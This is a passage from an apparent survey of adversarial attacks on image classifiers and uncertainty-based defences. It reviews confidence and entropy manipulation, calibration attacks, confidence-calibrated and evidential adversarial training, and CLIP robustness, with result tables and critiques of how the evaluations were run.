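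The test therefore shows that an attacker can manipulate the consistency score, but it does not show that stable mistakes are rare. Rewarding stability only for wrong predictions would be a fairer test of whether they are. Kalita and Singh say that a stronger or differently weighted attack may break the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness. They also report no adaptive results for embedding drift, their best detector against ordinary PGD.

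### Raising and lowering entropy on purpose

An attacker may want to change the entropy rather than the predicted class. Raising it on ordinary images makes a threshold reject correct predictions, which could overwhelm the people who review rejected cases. Lowering it on unfamiliar images makes the system accept inputs it should reject.

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) tests both directions on a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. The network had two hidden layers of ten units each and learned to classify MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images came from notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J in the same format. Without an attack, predictive entropy was low for most digits and higher for most letters.

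Each perturbation had an L2 length of at most 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over the 784 pixels alters each by about 0.018. One version of the attack moved the average output for digits towards equal probabilities, to raise its entropy, and lowered the entropy for letters. A second version targeted a complete output distribution, either uniform or with all the probability on one class.

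Raising the entropy of digits at this budget left the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the full budget it also nearly removed the difference between the two groups. In the second version of the attack, raising entropy was again easier than lowering it.

Arce and colleagues then took an equal mixture of digits and letters and kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Before the attack, this filter removed mostly letters, and accuracy was high. The attack sharply reduced accuracy at every threshold. An uninformative filter would keep about as many letters as digits, limiting accuracy to about 50%, since no digit label is right for a letter.

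Averaging is a plausible explanation for the asymmetry. An attacker can raise the average's entropy by making each prediction uncertain or by making the predictions disagree, but lowering it to near zero requires nearly all of them to be confident in the same class. Arce and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their network is also very small, so an attacker might need a quite different budget for a larger image classifier.

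### Changing confidence without changing the label

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) changed the confidence of larger networks while keeping the predicted class the same. Its main experiments used Square Attack, which tries successive changes to the image and uses only the network's output probabilities. One version shrinks the difference between the top two probabilities, and another pushes the top probability towards 1. The table gives the mean confidence on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

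| Dataset and network | Before the attack | After lowering | After raising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.916 | 0.465 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 0.882 | 0.404 | 0.974 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 0.936 | 0.605 | 0.992 |
| Caltech-101, vision transformer | 0.825 | 0.536 | 0.881 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 0.980 | 0.591 | 0.998 |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 0.922 | 0.498 | 0.976 |

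On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 still classified 88.1% of images correctly after the attack. But its mean confidence was 0.465, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject at least 48% of its predictions. Expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, rose from 0.052 to 0.540.

Low confidence doesn't necessarily mean very high entropy here. The lowering attack succeeds if it produces a two-way tie, which a confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject but an entropy threshold of 1.0 could accept.

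Lowering confidence also took fewer queries to the network than raising it by the same amount. For CIFAR-100 images with confidence near 0.8, Obadinma and colleagues needed 6.5 queries on average to lower the ResNet-50's confidence by ten points and 9.8 to raise it by ten. Near 0.9, the figures were 8.5 and 36.5.

Part of this gap arises because the change is measured in probability rather than in logits. With two classes, going from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the margin by 0.54 logits, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 changes it by 0.81, which is 1.5 times as much. The ratio of queries was also 1.5. But the vision transformer needed 8.8 queries in one direction and 55.8 in the other, a ratio of about 6.3, so the shape of the softmax can't be the whole reason.

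Combining two networks gave only partial protection. Obadinma and colleagues made confidence-lowering examples on the vision transformer and tested them on an ensemble that averaged the transformer's probabilities with the ResNet-50's. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708 with Square Attack and to 0.637 with a PGD-based attack.

They also tested three existing detectors: LID, Mahalanobis distance, and SpectralDefense, which looks for traces of an attack in the frequency spectrum. The table gives each detector's AUROC for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

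| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | SpectralDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, changes the label | 0.901 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Square Attack, lowers confidence | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.705 |
| Square Attack, raises confidence | 0.639 | 0.781 | 0.523 |
| PGD, changes the label | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| PGD, lowers confidence | 0.645 | 0.831 | 0.749 |
| PGD, raises confidence | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.942 |

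With PGD, the confidence-lowering examples were harder for all three detectors to detect than the confidence-raising ones, and the same was true on the other two datasets. With Square Attack, the confidence-raising examples were harder to detect for Mahalanobis distance and SpectralDefense on every dataset. One reason may be that the attack stops once the confidence exceeds 0.99. On the ResNet-50, the median confidence-raising attack took a single query, so many of these images had probably changed very little.

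None of these calibration attacks turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the results don't settle whether low-confidence mistakes are easier to detect than confident ones. But they show that an attacker can aim for low confidence, and that detectors that work well against ordinary attacks can miss attacks that do this.

### What an evaluation has to report

The most useful figure is how often the system accepts a wrong answer under attack, at a threshold set on clean images. If an attack fools the classifier on 700 of 1,000 images and the detector flags 500 of those 700, the system accepts 200 wrong answers, a failure rate of 20%. This rate can't be calculated from the classifier's error rate and the detector's AUROC, because neither measures how many images both fool the classifier and pass the detector. An evaluation should also report the share of clean images that the system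 accepts and classifies correctly at the same threshold.

The failure rate should count every image on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. These should include an attack that maximises confidence in a wrong class and one that targets the detector's own score. The evaluation should also report the perturbation norm and budget, the number of steps and restarts, and what the attacker knows about the detector. If the system rejects inputs, a separate test should measure how many correct predictions an attacker can make it reject. A system meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs also needs a test in which the attacker lowers the entropy of its predictions on those inputs.

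A defence's low failure rate may mean only that the attack searched poorly, and some checks can reveal this. If the attacker may change an image without limit, they could replace it with a confidently classified photograph from another class, so the defence should fail nearly 100% of the time. Loosening a limit should never make an attack less successful, because every example that met the stricter limit also meets the looser one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's constrained attack fails this check, since it succeeded more often under its tightest limit than under the next tightest. An evaluator can also plant known adversarial examples in a defence and see whether the attack finds them.

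Testing on more images gives a tighter limit on how often an attack succeeds. If an attack causes no misclassifications that pass the confidence check on 500 randomly chosen images, its true success rate is probably below about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit applies only to the attack tested, and a stronger one could still succeed on most of the same images.

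## Can a classifier be trained to be unsure when it is attacked?

Ordinary training doesn't require a network to lower its confidence on adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues' reinforcement-learning network gave low-confidence predictions under PGD, but only as a side effect of its training. A developer can instead make uncertainty on adversarial examples part of the training objective, so that a confidence threshold can detect them.

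### What adversarial training asks for

Adversarial training attacks each training image, then trains the network to classify the attacked version correctly:

min_w E[ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, w the network's weights and L the cross-entropy loss. The loss reaches zero only when the true class has all the probability, so training pushes the network towards confident, correct answers everywhere inside the budget but does not constrain its answers outside the budget. A common variant uses half clean and half attacked images in each batch, which improves accuracy on clean images but usually weakens robustness.

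Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that attacks often succeed just beyond the perturbation limit used in training because the network has learned to be confident up to that limit and nothing in its training makes it less confident past it. They argue that a uniform prediction, unlike a confident one, can sensibly extend to arbitrary regions of image space.

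Requiring confident predictions can also create conflicting targets within the perturbation budget ε. Stutz and colleagues consider two points on a line, exactly ε apart, with different labels. An attack can move either point onto the other, so adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points. The best classifier then always predicts the more common label, and its error rate is the share of points with the other label. If the target at distance ε is instead uniform, with equal probability on each label, the classifier can get both points right.

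### A target that fades to uniform

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) replaces the label of an attacked image with a mixture:

target = λ(δ) · one-hot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · uniform, where λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

The one-hot part of the target puts all the probability on the true class. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the weight on this part fall quickly as the perturbation grows. The table shows the resulting targets for ten classes.

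| Size of the perturbation | λ | True class | Each other class | Entropy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ε/10 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 | 1.97 |
| ε/2 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| ε | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.30 |

With the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.03, changing colour values by one step of 1/255 uses 13% of the budget and already lowers the target probability for the true class to 0.32. The other half of each batch is clean images with their ordinary labels. The network therefore has to learn to become much less confident in response to changes that nobody could see.

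CCAT also uses a different attack in training. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the true class, which need not give any single wrong class a high probability. CCAT trains against an attack that raises the largest wrong-class probability, max_(k≠y) f_k(x + δ), because confident mistakes are the ones that pass a threshold. Stutz and colleagues found that this search tended to oscillate, so their version takes a step only if it improves the objective, and otherwise reduces the step size. They also start one run from the clean image, which worked well against CCAT, plausibly because the trained network's output is nearly flat over most of the budget and an attack that starts from a random point has little gradient to follow.

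### An error rate that allows for rejection

Stutz and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. On SVHN, this put CCAT's threshold at about 0.6. They then measure the confidence-thresholded robust error:

RErr(τ) = (images with a permitted version that passes τ and is misclassified) / (images with any permitted version that passes τ)

Suppose attacks on 1,000 images find an accepted mistake for 300, and 960 images have at least one version that passes. The error is 300/960, or 31.3%, compared with 30% if we divide by all 1,000 images. The two rates are usually close because the clean image is itself a permitted version, so nearly every image counts in the denominator. With τ = 0, every input passes and the formula gives the ordinary robust error.

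The evaluation used 1,000 images per dataset and several white-box and black-box attacks, and counted only the most confident mistake found for each image. The table compares a ResNet-20 trained with CCAT to one trained with the half-and-half version of adversarial training. The only attacks used in training either network were L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an L0 budget limits how many places in the image may change.

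| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (seen in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

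On SVHN, CCAT did better than adversarial training against every attack. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse against the attack it was trained on, and the attacks found accepted mistakes for about two thirds of the images. Doubling the L∞ budget there raised both networks' error above 90%, so low confidence didn't extend reliably beyond the training budget. On MNIST, low confidence did extend to a larger budget, as the method intends. Raising the budget from the 0.3 used in training to 0.4 increased CCAT's error from 7.4% to 11.9% and adversarial training's from 1.7% to 100%.

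CCAT was most successful on inputs far from any photograph. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and searched nearby for images that would get confident predictions. On CIFAR-10, 75.0% of these images passed the adversarially trained network's threshold, and none passed CCAT's.

### Did the attacks find the worst mistakes?

The evaluation was adaptive and more thorough than most, but it appears to have missed many mistakes. On SVHN, at the perturbation limit used in training, the best single run against CCAT produced an error rate of 23.6%, and combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. Against adversarial training, the best single run reached 52.1% and all runs combined reached 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack, but separate runs against it kept finding different mistakes, so further runs would probably find more. This makes 39.1% a less reliable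 estimate of the worst-case error than 56.0%.

The L2 results are also inconsistent with the L∞ results. An image in either dataset has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each by at most 0.03 has an L2 length of at most 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66. The L2 budget of 2 therefore permits every image that the L∞ budget of 0.03 permits, so the error under it should be at least as high. Yet CCAT's error was lower under the L2 budget on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, where it was 52.2% compared with 68.4%.

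Different denominators can't explain the gap. CCAT accepted about 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 98% of clean SVHN images, so if the tests used the same images, the mistakes found under L∞ imply L2 errors of at least about 65% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on SVHN. The L2 attacks must have missed many of these mistakes. CCAT may still be more robust than adversarial training in this norm, but its advantage is smaller than the table shows.

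### What rejection costs

By design, the threshold rejects about 1% of correct predictions on clean images. On CIFAR-10, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of all clean images and 6.7% of those it accepted. The table combines these three figures to estimate what happened to every 100 clean images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
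| Adversarial, half clean images | 82.6 | 15.1 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, attacked images only | 79.8 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| CCAT | 89.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, CCAT loses fewer than two correct answers per 100 images and accepts slightly fewer wrong ones. About four in five of the clean images it rejects would have been misclassified. Adversarial training loses many more correct answers because it makes the network less accurate on clean images. Stutz and colleagues report that loosening the threshold to keep only 98% or 95% of correct predictions reduced the errors only slightly.

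CCAT has a larger drawback when an attacker wants the system to give no answer. It trains the network to give almost uniform predictions at half the perturbation budget, so a small perturbation can be enough to make the network reject an image it would have classified correctly. Adversarial training instead trains the network to keep the correct answer. The confidence-thresholded error doesn't show this difference, because a network that rejected every perturbed image would score well. CCAT therefore suits a system that can send rejected images to a person better than one that has to keep working during an attack.

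### Making the wrong classes equally likely

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, change how the classifier is trained, without using adversarial examples. They want it to stay confident in the true class and divide the remaining probability evenly among the wrong classes. An attack that promotes one wrong class would then make those probabilities uneven.

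Their detection score is the non-maximal entropy. It leaves out the predicted class, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and takes their entropy. The maximum is ln(K − 1), or 2.20 for ten classes, and low values count as suspicious. If c is the confidence, softmax entropy splits into two parts:

H(p) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c) + (1 − c) · (non-maximal entropy)

At a confidence of 0.99, softmax entropy therefore includes only a hundredth of the non-maximal entropy. The new score measures how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, which barely affects softmax entropy when the prediction is confident.

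To produce even probabilities, Pang and colleagues train with reverse cross-entropy:

L = −Σ_(k≠y) (1/(K − 1)) ln p_k

Reverse cross-entropy teaches the network to give the true class the lowest probability and all other classes equal ones. After training, the sign of every logit is reversed. If the trained network gives the true class a logit of −5 and the other nine classes 0, the reversed logits are 5 and 0. The true class then has a probability of 0.943, and each of the others has 0.006. Label smoothing, which mixes some uniform probability into the labels, also encourages equal probabilities for the wrong classes, but it teaches the network never to be fully confident. Reverse cross-entropy avoids this. It had little effect on accuracy in tests on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-32 misclassified 7.02% of images, compared with 7.13% after ordinary training, and a ResNet-56 misclassified 6.60%,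 compared with 6.49%.

The argument for detection is geometric. Suppose a clean image has equal probabilities for all the wrong classes, and the attacker has to keep them equal. When one wrong class becomes as probable as the true class, all the others do too, so the image reaches the boundary with a confidence of only 1/K. The attacker must either make the wrong-class probabilities unequal or accept very low confidence. But this holds only up to the boundary, because deep inside the region of a wrong class, the network may again give all the other classes equal probabilities, and both scores would look normal.

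The table gives the AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 under fixed attacks, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Each pair gives the result for ordinary training first and reverse cross-entropy second. Kernel density measures how close an image's final-layer features are to those of training images in the predicted class.

| Attack | Confidence | Non-maximal entropy | Kernel density |
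|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.715 / 0.926 | 0.669 / 0.914 | 0.997 / 0.980 |
| BIM | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.646 / 0.702 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| JSMA | 0.992 / 0.995 | 0.273 / 0.919 | 0.858 / 0.954 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.995 / 0.996 | 0.502 / 0.947 | 0.953 / 0.982 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.288 / 0.536 | 0.754 / 0.918 |

Training with reverse cross-entropy made non-maximal entropy a far better score, except against confident mistakes on the harder dataset. There, raising κ from 0 to 10 lowered its AUROC from 0.947 to 0.536, close to chance. On MNIST its AUROC stayed at 0.934, even though confidence had an AUROC of only 0.001. The harder dataset seems to make it easier for an attack to produce a confident wrong prediction with a normal balance among the other classes.

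Pang and colleagues chose kernel density as their main detector and tested an attack designed to evade it. The attack penalised densities below the median for training images. On CIFAR-10, the density reached at least that median for all the examples made against the ordinary network and for 88% of those made against the reverse cross-entropy network. The changes to the images were larger for the reverse cross-entropy network, with a root-mean-square size of 3.89 steps per colour value, compared with 1.26 for the ordinary network.

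Pang and colleagues argue that the noise is large enough for people to see, so the examples hardly count as adversarial. This argument is more convincing for MNIST, where the average change was 31.59 steps and only 23% of examples met the target. A change of 3.89 steps is less than half the root-mean-square size of an attack using the full L∞ budget of 8/255, although individual pixels may change by more. On CIFAR-10, training made evasion harder but didn't prevent it, and the test didn't separately measure attacks aimed at non-maximal entropy.

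### Uncertainty under attack in CLIP

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text. It can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on those classes. Its logits are the similarities between the image and the descriptions, divided by a temperature.

In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, using 100 steps and an L∞ budget of 1/255. All three lowered both accuracy and softmax entropy on most of the datasets. Carlini–Wagner did so even though its usual version, with κ = 0, stops near a tie. The version used here worked within a fixed budget rather than looking for the smallest perturbation, which removes the usual reason to stop there.

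A small budget may be enough to lower entropy because CLIP is often unsure even on clean images, so the attack has only a small margin to overcome. CLIP's accuracy on clean images averaged 64.45% and was as low as 20.16% on a set of aircraft types.

The proposed remedy treats the logits as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Each class has a parameter

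α_k = exp((s_k + 1) / τ′)

where s_k is the similarity between the image and the description of class k, and τ′ is 0.07. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. That average is a softmax, but the sum also carries information, since a larger sum means that the distribution is more concentrated around its average.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on attacked images with two losses: the cross-entropy with the true label, and the KL divergence from the Dirichlet distribution for the attacked image to the one for the clean image. This is meant to make the model as uncertain about an attacked image as about the clean one, whereas CCAT moves its output on attacked images towards uniform. If the method worked perfectly, entropy couldn't be used to detect attacks, though it would still be higher on images that are difficult even without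 an attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.45% | 0.51% |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.83% | 28.74% |
| Cross-entropy and matching probabilities | 45.05% | 28.80% |
| Cross-entropy and matching Dirichlet distributions | 54.17% | 30.58% |

On average over the 16 datasets, most of the benefit is in clean accuracy. Lu and colleagues also report that attacks lower entropy less than they do in the original CLIP, and that confidence matches accuracy better than with earlier methods. The attacks in these comparisons aim to change the label, so the comparisons give little evidence about an attacker who aims for a particular entropy.

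The study's comparison of uncertainty scores also has a problem, because it computes the uncertainty due to ambiguity at one temperature and the uncertainty due to lack of evidence at another. Temperature can change the order of the scores, as it can for softmax entropy, and the AUROC for detecting errors may change with it. The study uses two temperatures on the grounds that temperature changes only the size of the scores. But at a temperature of 0.01, an image with similarities of 0.30, 0 and 0 has a larger total of α than an image with three similarities of 0.25, and at 0.07 it has a smaller total.

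### Training for rejection with evidence

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) applies a related idea to networks trained from scratch. Its method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), also makes the network output Dirichlet parameters α, and rejects an image if the entropy of the average probabilities is too high. The network is trained on clean images with a loss that penalises evidence for wrong classes. A second loss penalises the difference between ln α on a clean image and on its attacked version, and the attack used in training is optimised to maximise that difference.

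Limiting the change in ln α also limits how confident a mistake can be. The average probabilities are the softmax of ln α, so the values of ln α act as logits. If an attack changes each of them by at most r, the gap between two classes changes by at most 2r. An image with a clean margin of m can change class only if m is at most 2r, and the wrong class leads the original one by at most 2r − m. With two classes, r = 0.5 and m = 0.4, the mistake's confidence is at most 0.65. Training encourages a small r but doesn't guarantee one.

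Sournac and colleagues compare methods with the AUGRC. This measure accepts images in order of increasing uncertainty, records the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, and averages this share as the proportion accepted rises from 0 to 1. Lower is better. If e is the error rate and AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, the definition gives

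AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

A method can therefore improve the AUGRC just by making fewer mistakes. With basic data augmentation on CIFAR-10, EV-AT had an accuracy of 55.38% and an AUGRC of 10.70% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Even a perfect uncertainty score would have given an AUGRC of 9.95% at that accuracy.

On average, EV-AT improved both accuracy and rejection over the best earlier method, TRADES-AWP. TRADES trains a network to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images, and AWP also perturbs the weights during training. Averaged over clean and AutoAttack images and four kinds of augmentation, EV-AT had an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52, compared with 70.29% and 7.68 for TRADES-AWP. The advantage under attack was smaller when Sournac and colleagues used entropy as the score for every method and attacked with 100 steps of PGD. With Cutout, an augmentation that masks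 part of each training image, the AUGRC on attacked images was 13.14 for EV-AT and 13.41 for TRADES-AWP.

### Are adversarially trained networks less overconfident?

Making a classifier more robust doesn't necessarily make its uncertainty more useful for identifying errors. With basic augmentation, ordinary adversarial training had 51.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, and entropy separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.975. IKL-AT, a newer method that keeps clean and attacked outputs similar, had a higher accuracy of 56.18% but a lower AUROC of 0.932.

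Rejection is probably harder than these high AUROCs suggest. IKL-AT and EV-AT were both about 60% accurate under PGD with 100 steps. At that accuracy, their AUGRCs with Cutout imply AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.79, compared with 0.903 and 0.961 under AutoAttack. PGD caused fewer mistakes than AutoAttack, but they were harder to reject. A likely reason is that PGD keeps raising the loss after it has found a wrong label, while AutoAttack only has to find one.

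Adversarial training still seems to help a great deal. When Kalita and Singh attacked ordinary networks with PGD at 8/255, the very few predictions that remained right usually had lower confidence than the wrong ones (AUROC 0.06). Adversarially trained networks were usually less confident when they were wrong.

That isn't enough for reliable rejection. Sournac and colleagues measured how many AutoAttack images three earlier methods could accept with no more than 5% of the accepted images misclassified. TRADES-AWP could accept 26%, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%, although all three classified about half of the attacked images correctly. With a perfect uncertainty score, each could have accepted more than half.

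Unlike the attacks against CCAT, none of the attacks in this benchmark searches for the most confident mistake. Running that search against EV-AT, with a threshold set on clean images, would show how much of its advantage remains when the attacker knows about the rejection rule.
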